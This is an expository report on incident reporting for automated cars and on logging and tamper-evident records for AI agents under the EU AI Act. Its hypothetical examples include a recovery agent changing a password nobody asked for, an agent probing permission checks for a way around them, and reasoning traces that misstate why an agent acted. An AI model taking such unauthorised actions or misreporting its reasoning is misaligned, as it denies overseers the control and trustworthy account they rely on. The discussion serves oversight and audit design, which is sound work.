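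A company that lacks some of the information must still file on time, explain the omission and supply the information later. If it learns material new information on certain points, such as the severity of an injury or whether the automation was engaged, it must file an update by the 15th of the following month. The 2025 amendment dropped the requirement to send updates at set intervals even when nothing had changed.

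NHTSA intends to publish most of what it receives, but a company may ask it to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating within its design limits, and the narrative. The last two are important for judging an emergency manoeuvre because they help show whether the system should have been driving there and what it did.

Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes* relays a late 2024 Reuters report that the presidential transition team recommended repealing NHTSA's crash reporting order because it required "excessive" data collection. NHTSA kept the order but loosened its requirements.

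Federal agencies need approval from the Office of Management and Budget to collect information from the public. The approval for these reports began in March 2023 and lasted three years. In March 2026 NHTSA asked for an extension, but by May it was asking for a "reinstatement", according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), which suggests that the approval had lapsed. Comments closed on 25 June. US law generally protects people from penalties for not answering a federal information request that lacks a valid approval, so a company accused of missing a report during the possible lapse should check the dates, although continuing to file is much safer.

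Crash reports also miss some of the harm that most concerns NHTSA. In a July 2026 letter to developers, quoted in Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026), the agency described "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances. A car can do either without hitting anything, in which case the order requires no report.

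### What California counts instead

California's April 2026 rules cover more events short of a crash. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists system failures, vehicle immobilisations and hard braking as the new safety metrics. The rules also expand collision reporting and require companies to report miles travelled, which allows event rates to be compared across fleets. A fleet with 40 immobilisations in 100,000 miles has 100 times the rate of a fleet with 40 in ten million miles.

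These measures replace the disengagement report. Companies testing in California used to send the DMV an annual list of occasions when the test driver took over for safety reasons or the technology failed and gave up control. The DMV's announcement presents the change as a modernisation of its data requirements and does not discuss the old report's faults. A company could lower its count by testing on quiet roads. A cautious driver who took over early made the technology look worse than a driver who waited. And driver takeovers could no longer be counted once the cars had no driver aboard.

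Hard braking and immobilisation are better measures for this purpose because they describe what the car did. Officials can use them to compare fleets that have test drivers with fleets without them, provided both have to report. But a company stops reporting hard braking when it moves from testing to commercial service and starts carrying paying passengers.

The police notice can partly make up for this. Suppose a commercial robotaxi crosses a solid line to avoid a cyclist who has fallen, and an officer sees only the crossing. The officer may issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass on to the DMV within 72 hours. A manoeuvre that prevented an injury can therefore reach the regulator as an alleged traffic violation. The company should save the sensor data immediately, since it may be the only evidence that the crossing was justified.

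### Cruise's missing manoeuvre

The best-known reporting failure involving an automated car still concerns Cruise's crash of 2 October 2023. The car braked, struck a pedestrian and stopped. It then tried to pull over to the side of the road, as its designers had intended it to do after certain collisions, and dragged the pedestrian, who was trapped underneath.

Cruise told NHTSA about the impact but left out the dragging, both in its first report and in the update due ten days after the crash. In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, imposed a $112,500 penalty. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and closer supervision of the company's reporting in September. In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine to settle a federal charge of filing a false report, under a deferred prosecution agreement.

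The penalties totalled about $2.1 million, a small loss compared with that of the company's California permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, so there is no longer a Cruise fleet to supervise.

A log of the kind that Regulation 157 requires would have made the omission harder to sustain. It has separate flags for a detected collision and the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre, but it would have shown that the car began to move again after the impact only if the pull-over had its own entry. On NHTSA's form, that movement is recorded only if the company describes it in the narrative. A regulator that had received the log with the first report would have known what to ask about.

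### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit query, which checks whether a company is meeting its legal duties, after finding that Tesla had filed "numerous" crash reports several months or more after the crashes (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them. It submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others gradually. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

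The explanation matters legally because the deadline runs from the day a company has notice of a crash. If a car's data never reached Tesla, the company may not have known about the crash. If the data arrived but nobody processed them, Tesla is in a weaker position, since the order's definition of notice includes reports from the vehicle itself. NHTSA wrote to Tesla about the inquiry on 25 September 2025, in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), and again on 10 October, when the inquiry was still open and NHTSA had made no finding against the company.

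The order sets the maximum penalty at $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single report filed 180 days late could in theory cost $5 million, more than twice what Cruise paid in total. Cruise's case suggests that actual penalties are likely to be far below the maximum.

Late reports also distort the public data. Anyone who compared manufacturers before Tesla's batch arrived would have counted too few Tesla crashes. The totals are difficult to compare even when every report is on time. By late 2024 Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes reported, according to the Reuters figures in Engadget. But Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that Tesla has more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collects more crash data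 from them in real time. A manufacturer whose cars send back little data will learn of fewer crashes and so report fewer. NHTSA has also found that companies sometimes reported driver assistance as an automated driving system, or the reverse.

### Interventions that work and go unreported

The motorway stop in November did not result in a crash. It produced seven log entries, which the DSSAD rules do not require the manufacturer to send to anyone. In the United States, NHTSA's order would not cover the same stop, and in California it would count as hard braking only if the car belonged to a test fleet. The new UN rules might cover it as a "significant" occurrence, depending on how regulators apply the term.

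The first reason to report emergency stops is that a regulator that receives only crash reports cannot tell how often a system brakes for nothing or overrules a driver who was right. Such phantom braking has injured test drivers, but a single event looks like bad luck until somebody counts them all. Nuclear regulators already count mistaken reactor shutdowns, the equivalent in their field.

Near misses are also far more common than crashes, so they can give an earlier warning. At the October 2026 session, the European Commission presented research on SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving whose data contain 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. A simple measure, the distance to the vehicle ahead, separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This supports using such measures to spot danger, but it does not establish that reporting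 near misses makes automated cars safer, because the drivers were human and the test compared crashes with normal driving.

The main argument against reporting every emergency manoeuvre individually is volume. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA estimates that a crash report takes a company two hours to prepare, and that complying with the whole order takes companies 19,208 hours a year. If a fleet of 2,500 robotaxis made one emergency manoeuvre per car per week, individual reports would take 260,000 hours a year, more than 13 times the current national total. Nuclear operators can report every automatic shutdown because there are few reactors and they rarely shut down.

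A more serious objection is that reporting could change how the cars drive. A company that expects criticism for every hard stop has a reason to make its cars brake later, or just gently enough to stay under the reporting threshold. The disengagement report gave test drivers a similar incentive not to take control. Reporting also raises a privacy concern, since images of a near miss may show passers-by who had no part in it.

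These objections apply to requiring a full report for every event, but much less to requiring a count. A company could send a quarterly total of emergency manoeuvres with the miles driven, and keep the detailed records for a regulator to sample. It could file full reports only for the cases most likely to reveal a fault, such as a stop with no recognised object, an injury to someone in the car, or a suppressed driver input. California already has a form with most of the necessary fields, so extending hard-braking reports to commercial fleets would be a small change. To discourage companies from tuning their cars to brake just below the reporting threshold, the DMV could ask how many stops fell into each band of braking force, including the bands just below the threshold.

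## Deciding what an AI system must log

An automated car's recorder can log a fixed list of events, because a lane-keeping system does only a few things. A software agent can send an email, delete a file or cut off a server, and its developers cannot list every possible action in advance. European law will require logs from some of these agents but lets the provider decide most of what they contain, so the provider has to work out what an investigator will need later.

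### What the AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's logging duty covers "high-risk" systems, a legal class that depends mainly on what a system is for. The basic rule, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, is that such a system must be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events relevant to identifying when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, to the provider's monitoring after release, and to the operator's monitoring during use.

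Article 12 lists minimum log fields for only one type of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that looks for wanted people in a crowd. Logs for these systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the article gives only the three purposes. It does not expressly require any log to show why a system acted.

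Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how the operator can collect, store and interpret the logs, according to the European Commission's *Article 13* page. An operator who has no key to the codes cannot use an entry that reads "rule 12, action 4".

Article 19, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same duty for operators. Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months is short for holding a company to account. If an agent wrongly rejects a job applicant on 10 January 2028, the minimum period ends on 10 July, and if the applicant first consults a lawyer in August, the log may be gone.

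The words "under their control" also matter when an agent runs on the provider's servers. The operator may then hold little more than the results, so its contract with the provider should say who keeps which logs.

None of these articles applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private company could therefore put an agent into service in November 2027 and, without significantly changing its design, never have to meet Article 12's logging requirements.

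### Agents outside the duty

Whether an agent is high-risk depends on what it is used for, not on how freely it can act. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples of the Annex III fields. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, point out that judging creditworthiness is high-risk but pure fraud detection is not. An agent that refuses a loan will therefore need an Article 12 log, while one that freezes a payment as suspected fraud may not, even though the freeze takes effect at once and can leave a customer without money.

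Most coding agents, office assistants and agents that defend a company's own network are also outside the high-risk class, unless someone uses them for a listed purpose such as the safety of critical infrastructure. The amended Act lists "Agentic AI" among the technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems, but this code does not make an agent high-risk.

Whether AI built into a product must keep logs depends largely on whether it is a "safety component". The 2026 amendments exclude AI used only for convenience, user assistance or similar non-safety purposes from this category, but include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A function that stops a medical pump when it detects an overdose would therefore be a safety component.

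Factory machinery is now handled separately. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into the machinery rules through further legislation, which should apply by 2 August 2028. The articles to be carried over include Article 19 but not Article 26, so a robot's maker would have to keep logs, but the factory that runs it might not have to.

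An operator outside the high-risk class may still have to explain its agent's actions to a customer, a court or another regulator, so it needs much the same log even though no statute requires one.

### What the draft standards ask for

Two draft standards fill in some of the detail. One, the *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1) from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), covers Article 12 directly. If the EU cites the final version in its Official Journal, a provider who follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The draft went out for public enquiry on 28 May 2026, and publication is forecast for 30 May 2027.

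It refers to a more general draft international standard, ISO/IEC 24970 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). National standards bodies had until 10 February 2026 to vote on the draft, and the European edition is forecast for 14 June 2027. If both standards are published on time, providers will have less than six months to apply them before December 2027.

The ISO/IEC draft groups the events that should start a log entry by where they come from. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

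| Origin | Events | Example from an agent that defends a network |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Software error; unusual input; possible attack; user's request and its outcome; information sent to a user | An employee asks for a new password and the reset fails |
| Automated monitoring | Adversarial attack; unwanted bias; input outside the system's domain; model drift (a change in performance over time) | Alerts start to arrive in a format the provider never tested |
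| Human oversight | Interventions by users or operators | An engineer lifts the agent's block on an account |

CEN's draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. An unanswered call for help is therefore an event, and it may be the most important one after an emergency intervention. CEN's other examples include sensor readings, security status, falling accuracy and poor data quality. The draft also improves on the six-month minimum. If a foreseeable harm would be irreversible, the provider must arrange for logs to last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it.

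The table has no trigger for an action that nobody approved. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association VDE, summarises the fields that the ISO/IEC draft requires, and most of them concern errors: the code, severity, failed operation, retries, fallback and recovery. If an agent cuts off the wrong server without a technical fault, there is no error to record in those fields.

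CEN's definition of traceability has a similar limit. It requires the log to let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A system can meet both conditions and still have intervened without good reason.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* that an operator needs more than an organisation chart to prove oversight. It needs to show who the reviewer was, what that person could decide, what triggers an intervention and where a problem goes next.

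### A worked log entry

Suppose that a Belgian wholesaler runs a security agent on its own network, using a model from another company. The head of IT security has given the agent standing permission to isolate one server at a time for up to 30 minutes. Early on Tuesday 17 November 2026, files on one server start turning into unreadable data, as they would in a ransomware attack. A useful log entry would look like this:

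| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and event | Case 1117-03, event 4 |
| Time (UTC+1) | Trigger 03:12:08; command 03:12:10; server isolated 03:12:11 |
| Model version | Security agent, instance 7; model release 4.2; instructions version 31 |
| Trigger | Rule 12 (over 500 files encrypted in a minute); reading of 1,840 on server FS-04 |
| Information available | File activity at 03:12:07; maintenance calendar showed no planned work; last backup 01:00; six users connected |
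| Options considered | Alert only (too slow); suspend the account (process would continue); isolate FS-04 (chosen); isolate all file servers (no permission) |
| Permission relied on | Security policy 9, version 4, clause 2: one server, 30 minutes |
| Action | Isolate FS-04 |
| Tool and parameters | Network switch controller; host FS-04; 30 minutes; administrator's connection stays open |
| Outcome | Controller reported success; separate traffic check at 03:12:15 agreed; six users lost access |
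| Human contacted | On-call engineer paged 03:12:11; answered 03:19:41 |

An investigator can see that the server was cut off for seven and a half minutes before a person could overrule the agent, and that the agent chose the narrowest option it expected to work.

Suppose the engineer then finds that a colleague was encrypting the files on purpose and forgot to put the job in the calendar. The intervention was unnecessary but reasonable given the information available, as with the reactor's faulty water-level instrument. The entry also shows the wholesaler that the calendar, rather than the detection rule, needs fixing.

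If the agent had isolated every file server, the permission field would be empty because no clause in the policy allows that, and the entry would document an unplanned action. But a model might cite a clause that does not apply, so ordinary software outside the model should check the permission and fill in the field. That software should also log the requests it refuses, so that someone can investigate an agent that repeatedly requests forbidden actions before it finds a way around the check.

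Logging should begin before an intervention is over. In the design that Guda and colleagues describe, software writes one record before a tool runs and another when it finishes. If the system crashes in between, the first record has no matching second record, which shows that the tool may have run. The software also numbers events consecutively within each case, so a missing event leaves a visible gap. Signing and chaining the entries is a further step that makes later changes detectable.

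### Which fields are worth their cost

The time, the model version and the name of the action take almost no space to log. The log should also record the agent's instructions, settings and tools, because its behaviour depends on these as well as on the model version. Even with all of this recorded, the agent may act differently when run again, so a rerun can't prove what it did the first time.

Recording the information available to the system when it acted takes a lot of storage, but no other field can replace it. A log can save space by referring to a source that stays the same, such as a numbered policy, but it needs a copy of a live feed. Guda and colleagues saw the need for version numbers when an agent that checked bank customers' identities kept applying an old policy while a new one waited for approval. The agent put customers through extra checks they no longer needed, and internal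 auditors found the problem before the system's own monitoring detected it. Each record now includes the policy document's identifier, a fingerprint of its version and the time the agent retrieved it.

If the software asks a language model to fill in the list of options considered, the model can produce a sensible list that played no part in its choice. It is safer to log options that left some trace, such as a request that the permission check blocked, and to label any list that the model wrote.

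Tool parameters can contain passwords and customers' names, but they are often the only record of how far an action went, so an operator should mask the sensitive values and keep the rest. The design in Guda and colleagues stores only a hash of what each tool received and returned. A hash is a short code calculated from the data, and an investigator can use it to check that a surviving copy is genuine. Deleted data cannot be recovered from a hash, so storing only the hash is not enough for actions with outside effects.

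When the stakes are high, the outcome field needs a second source, because a tool's "success" message may mean only that the tool accepted the command. The traffic check in the wholesaler's log was such a source, and it took one extra query. Naming the person contacted can turn the log into a way of monitoring staff. The log can instead record a role code, with the key stored separately so that an investigator can look up the name when there is a reason to.

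The hardest case is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working through a task. It can show the model's plan, the alternatives it dropped and the document that changed its approach. Sometimes it is the only sign that an agent recognised a restriction and decided to work around it. But the trace may not reflect how the model reached its decision. A model can act on something it never mentions, or write a justification for a choice it has already made. Traces are also long and can repeat private material, and some providers show their customers only a summary.

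Parts of a trace can be checked against the log. If the wholesaler's agent wrote that it had consulted the maintenance calendar but the log contains no query to the calendar, that part of its explanation is false. If the log does contain the query, the agent read the calendar, but the entry may not have influenced its decision. It is sensible to keep traces of interventions as leads for investigators and to base findings on the tool calls, inputs and results.

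### Several agents and outside tools

When a system has more than one agent, the usual failure is that every part keeps a log but nobody can link the logs. Guda and colleagues saw this in a consumer credit business, where one agent coordinated four others that checked identity documents, fetched credit records, looked up payment rules and decided whether a customer needed further checks. The tool logs were good enough for fixing bugs, but an auditor who started from a rejected applicant's case number could not reliably find the searches and policy checks behind the decision. US credit law required the lender to be able to explain that decision.

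The lender fixed this by including the case number in every tool call, so internal auditors could reconstruct the full chain of calls for any case. It first had to change, retest and revalidate every existing tool, so anyone building a new system should require the number from the start.

A case number groups events but doesn't show who asked for what. Each event therefore also needs a link to the one that caused it. The wholesaler's log might continue:

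- Event 5, caused by event 4: the security agent asks a recovery agent to check the 01:00 backup.
- Event 6, caused by event 5: the recovery agent queries an outside backup company, which replies that the backup is intact.
- Event 7, caused by event 5: the recovery agent changes the password on the backup account.

The instruction in event 5 was to check the backup, and nobody asked for a new password, so event 7 was an unplanned action. The links show where the recovery agent departed from its instructions. Without them, event 7 would look like routine maintenance. The links also preserve the order of events when the clocks on different machines disagree.

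Each agent also needs its own identity. If five agents share one account, an outside tool's log will show a single user. Sharing is tempting, though. Guda and colleagues found that their agents had begun with broad service accounts because the lender's access system could not limit a credential to one agent's task. Some agents last only a few seconds, so their identifiers must outlast them. Someone also has to keep the combined record coherent, most naturally whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

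When a request leaves the operator's systems, the operator can log only the request and the reply. The backup company has the rest of the record, so the wholesaler should save the company's reference number for the request and settle in the contract how long the company will keep its records. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires the provider and its suppliers to specify in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, other than general-purpose AI models, so a provider that builds on such tools may have to add the logging itself.

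Guda and colleagues also prove mathematically that an automatic check, given only a case number, can tell whether the record of that case meets all their control conditions. The proof assumes that every tool call and model call goes through the logged route. If a forgotten script calls a tool directly, the call is not logged, and the check may then pass a case it should have failed. Guda and colleagues consider this the main practical danger. Even a complete record can describe a wrong decision. The practical evidence comes from a single deployment, described by people who worked on it, with no published audit records.

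Their design holds back a credit decision and sends the case to a person when the record is incomplete. This does not carry over to emergencies, because an agent facing a spreading attack can't wait for a complete record. The ISO/IEC draft requires the technical documentation to specify how the system handles logging failures, such as a full log memory. For an agent that intervenes, that choice is a safety decision. A reasonable rule would stop ordinary actions when logging fails but still allow a short list of emergency actions, with a temporary record on the local machine.

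### How much to keep

Recording everything can take far more storage than recording a structured entry for each action. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and each takes 2,000 actions a day, or 100,000 in total. A structured entry like the wholesaler's is about 2 kilobytes, while a full capture of everything the model read and wrote before acting might be 400 kilobytes. Over 183 days, the structured entries would fill about 37 gigabytes and the full captures 7,320 gigabytes.

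At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, the full capture would cost about $146 a month to store. Storage cost is no reason for this company to log less, although a provider with a thousand times the traffic would pay $146,000 a month. Privacy is a better reason, because a full capture includes every customer email, staff message and medical note that an agent opened, and six months of it would be valuable to anyone who broke in.

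Redaction reduces this risk but also removes evidence. In the credit deployment, software replaced personal details with codes before the data reached the model, and kept the key to the codes in a protected environment. The log of the model's inputs held far less personal data as a result, but the model could not settle unusual cases that depended on information outside the extracted fields, so people had to handle them.

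A company can also vary how long it keeps each kind of data:

| What the company keeps | Data held | Full content of an ordinary action |
|---|---|---|
| Structured entries for 183 days | 37 GB | Never kept |
| Full capture for 183 days | 7,320 GB | 183 days |
| Structured entries for 183 days, full capture for 7 days, and longer around interventions | 353 GB | 7 days |

The last row is based on ten interventions a day, with the full content of 50 actions around each one kept for 183 days. This approach uses about 5% of the storage that full capture needs, and private material from ordinary work is deleted after a week.

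This arrangement suits emergency interventions better than unplanned actions. The system can detect when it has made an emergency intervention and save the surrounding data, but an agent that changes a password without being asked usually won't flag the change as unusual. If the company's reviews tend to catch such actions after ten days, a seven-day buffer will already have deleted the evidence. Extending the buffer to 30 days would raise the total to about 1,270 gigabytes, which is still less than a fifth of full capture.

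## Keeping logs that can serve as evidence

A log can contain every useful field and still be weak evidence. The wholesaler's staff run the database that stores the security agent's log, so if the agent cuts off the wrong server, the people who may be blamed can edit the record. An investigator or a court will want to know whether the log is complete and unaltered, whether its times are right, and whether the system it names is the one that acted.

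Article 12 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, has no clause requiring that later changes to a log be detectable. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, written by a developer of log-signing software, overstates the problem when it argues that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it undetected. An ordinary log becomes more credible when another company's records agree with it. Without a second record, though, the operator can offer little more than its own assurance that the log is accurate.

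### A hash chain with three entries

A hash is a short code calculated from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one. With a good method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that controls what agents may do and calculates each log entry's hash from the previous hash, the entry's sequence number and the entry's contents.

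Suppose that the wholesaler's agent had exceeded its permission and isolated every file server. Its log might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters (a real SHA-256 hash is usually written with 64):

| No. | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:12:08 Mass encryption detected on FS-04 | 0000 | 4b7e |
| 2 | 03:12:10 Isolate all file servers | 4b7e | c915 |
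| 3 | 03:12:11 Page on-call engineer | c915 | 2fa0 |

A manager who wants to hide the mistake changes entry 2 to "Isolate FS-04". An auditor's software then goes through the chain from the start. For each entry it recalculates the hash and compares the result with the stored one, and it checks that the "previous hash" matches the entry above. Which check fails depends on how thorough the manager was:

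| What the manager changes | What the auditor's software finds |
|---|---|
| The text of entry 2 | Entry 2 now gives the hash 81d3, but the stored hash is c915 |
| The text and hash of entry 2 | Entry 3 still gives c915 as the previous hash, but entry 2 now has 81d3 |
| Deletes entry 2 | The numbering jumps from 1 to 3 |
| The text of entry 2 and every hash from there on | Nothing; the chain is consistent and now ends in 6e4c instead of 2fa0 |

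The last row shows the weakness of a bare hash chain. Anyone can calculate a hash, so anyone who can rewrite the whole table can produce a new chain that passes every check.

### Signatures and outside copies

A digital signature makes that rewrite harder. The signer uses a private key to produce a code for each entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, a manager who can edit the database can still calculate the hash 6e4c but cannot sign it.

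The agent must not be able to use the key either. Even if the key is kept on another machine, the agent could get a valid signature for an invented entry if that machine signs whatever the agent sends. The signing software should receive its entries from the software that carries out the tool calls.

Whoever controls the key at the company could still rebuild and re-sign the chain. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log run entirely by the operator may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust the operator. The company can address this by sending the latest hash to someone outside the company. If an auditor received 2fa0 on the night of the incident, a chain that ends in 6e4c cannot be the original.

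*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* stores the hashes on a blockchain, while *aiAuthZ* suggests storage that blocks changes or a public append-only log. An insurer or an outside auditor could also hold the hashes, since the holder's independence matters more than the technology.

A hash reveals almost nothing about the log's contents, so the operator can share it freely. But no one can recover a lost log from its hash, so the outside party should also hold an encrypted copy of the entries for serious interventions.

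If the wholesaler sends a hash every hour on the hour, the holder of the key has from 03:12 until 04:00 to rewrite the entries about the incident. Sending a hash immediately after every emergency intervention would be better, and it need not delay the intervention. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder designed to add less than a millisecond per event and to send its hashes out separately.

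### What a valid chain cannot prove

A chain protects only the entries added to it. If the agent's software never logged the order to isolate the other servers, the numbering has no gap and every check still passes. For this reason, *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small and the researchers chose the faults, but the result is to be expected, because a hash chain built over a false log protects the false version.

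An outside log can also be incomplete, because it records only the traffic that passes through it. To check for missing entries, an investigator needs to start with the records of the systems that received the commands. For example, the wholesaler's network switches would show how many servers lost their connection, whatever the agent's log contained.

UNECE's Regulation No. 157 partly protects against missing records in cars with lane-keeping systems. A driver cannot activate the system unless its recorder is working, and if the recorder fails during a journey, the system must normally prompt the driver to take over.

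*Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a proposal from the software company JFrog for signed records of agents' work, explains that a valid signature shows who produced a record and that it has not changed. The signature does not show that the record is correct or includes every relevant fact. If a faulty sensor reports 1,840 encrypted files when there are none, the signed log will preserve the wrong number. Signed entries can also be deleted, although an outside copy can reveal the deletion.

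It can be hard to prove which system took an action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user who requests a task, the agent that chooses an action, the software that holds the password and the service that receives the command may all be separate. The switch's log may therefore name only the security team's account, unless the agent has its own identity or the agent's log and the switch's log share a reference number.

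These gaps are a bigger problem for an operator trying to prove good behaviour than for an investigator trying to prove a breach. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* shows that one authentic record of an action, together with a complete list of what the agent was allowed to do, can be enough to prove that the agent broke a rule. Proving that it never broke one requires a complete record of its actions, and an operator cannot prove that its log is complete by signing it.

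### When two clocks disagree

The security agent's clock and the network switch's clock may differ, even if both logs are genuine. Suppose the switch's clock is two seconds behind. The agent orders the switch to isolate a server at 03:12:10, and the switch does so at 03:12:11 but records the time as 03:12:09.

| Order by timestamp | Source | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 03:12:08 | Agent's log | Mass encryption detected |
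| 03:12:09 | Switch's log | Server isolated |
| 03:12:10 | Agent's log | Command to isolate the server |

An investigator who merges the logs would see the server go offline a second before the agent gave the command. It would look as if somebody else had disconnected the server, or as if the operator had added the agent's entry later to cover for a person. If the investigator knows the switch's clock was two seconds slow, they can restore the true order by adding two seconds to its entry. The operator should therefore measure the difference between the clocks as soon as possible after an incident, before anyone resets them.

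Two timestamps from different clocks show which event came first only if they differ by more than twice the clocks' maximum error. European rules set very different limits on this error. The UNECE regulation allows a car's recorder an error of one second. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) requires high-frequency traders' clocks to stay within 100 microseconds (a ten-thousandth of a second) of Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

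| Activity | Largest permitted clock error | Gap needed to prove the order of events in two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Automated lane keeping | 1 second | More than 2 seconds |
| Trading by voice | 1 second | More than 2 seconds |
| Trading venue whose system takes over a millisecond to respond | 1 millisecond | More than 2 milliseconds |
| High-frequency trading | 100 microseconds | More than 200 microseconds |

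The limit for high-frequency trading is 10,000 times stricter than the one for cars, but traders who agree prices by voice get the same one-second tolerance as cars. The European Commission explains that the limit should suit the activity. A trading venue can receive several thousand orders in a second, while voice traders rarely produce several events in the same second.

Article 12 sets no limit on how far an AI system's clocks may differ, so operators have to choose one based on how fast the system acts. An agent that makes several tool calls a second needs clocks that agree to within milliseconds, at least on the systems it controls. Agreement to within one second is enough for an agent that sends a few emails an hour.

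Within one log, the order of events can matter more than their exact times. Regulation No. 157 allows several events to share a timestamp, but the recorder must then preserve their order. The sequence numbers in a hash chain also preserve the order of entries.

Another trading rule worth copying requires firms to document how their clocks trace back to UTC, identify the exact point at which the system applies a timestamp, and review the arrangement every year. The point matters because an agent's software might stamp a command when the model produces it, when the software sends it, or when the reply arrives. If the reply takes four seconds and the log does not identify the point used, investigators cannot tell whether the agent acted at the recorded time or four seconds earlier.

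Each entry's timestamp should also be in UTC or include the time zone. In Belgium, the clocks went back an hour on 25 October 2026, so 02:30 happened twice that night.

### Preserving the evidence

After an incident, the operator should first stop automatic deletion. If it deletes the full content of ordinary actions after seven days, material from 17 November will disappear on 24 November unless someone suspends deletion. The operator should also preserve the agent's instructions, settings and stored memory, and ask outside companies to keep their records of the event.

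A log can pass every hash-chain check even after the details of its entries have been erased. *aiAuthZ* describes a design in which a scheduled process erases the encrypted contents of old entries to protect privacy, but keeps the entries themselves, with their hashes and outcomes. An investigator who arrives after the erasure could therefore find a valid record that an agent acted, but not the contents of its command.

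Next, someone should export the evidence and begin a custody record, which lists everyone who handles it. The wholesaler's head of IT security wrote the agent's permission and may have to answer for it, so a colleague from another department should do the export.

| 17 November 2026 (UTC+1) | Who | What they did | Hash of the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:40 | Compliance officer | Suspended deletion and exported the agent's log | 93be |
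| 09:15 | Compliance officer | Gave a copy to an outside investigator | 93be |
| 11:30 | Investigator | Checked the copy and made another to work on | 93be |

The matching hashes show that the file did not change after 08:40, but not whether it changed between 03:12 and 08:40, so the outside copy from the night of the incident is still valuable.

The EU AI Act also protects high-risk AI systems themselves as evidence. Under Article 73(6) (European Commission, *Article 73*), a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

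Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency calls sends an ambulance to one caller instead of another without human approval, and the other caller dies. The provider's engineers want to change the ranking rule that night and test whether the change would have prevented the death. They should first save the model, its settings and the logs, then tell the authority exactly what they intend to change. Article 73(6) requires them to inform the authority but not to wait for its permission, so complying need not leave a dangerous system running.

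It is less clear whether the rule covers an urgent repair that is not part of an investigation, because the text refers to an "investigation which involves altering" the system. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) describes the Commission's draft guidance more broadly, as a ban on altering the system during the investigation without informing the authorities if the change could affect the analysis. The broader reading is safer for providers, because a repair can destroy the same evidence as a test.

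This part of Article 73(6) binds the provider, but an operator can also destroy evidence by changing the agent's instructions or letting it continue to work, since an agent that stores memories may change with every task. The contract between the provider and the operator should require the operator to save the agent's state and pause its ordinary work after a serious incident.

### The agent's own account

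An agent can usually explain its actions clearly within seconds, long before anyone has compared the logs. Research published in 2026 gives good reasons to check that explanation before reporting it.

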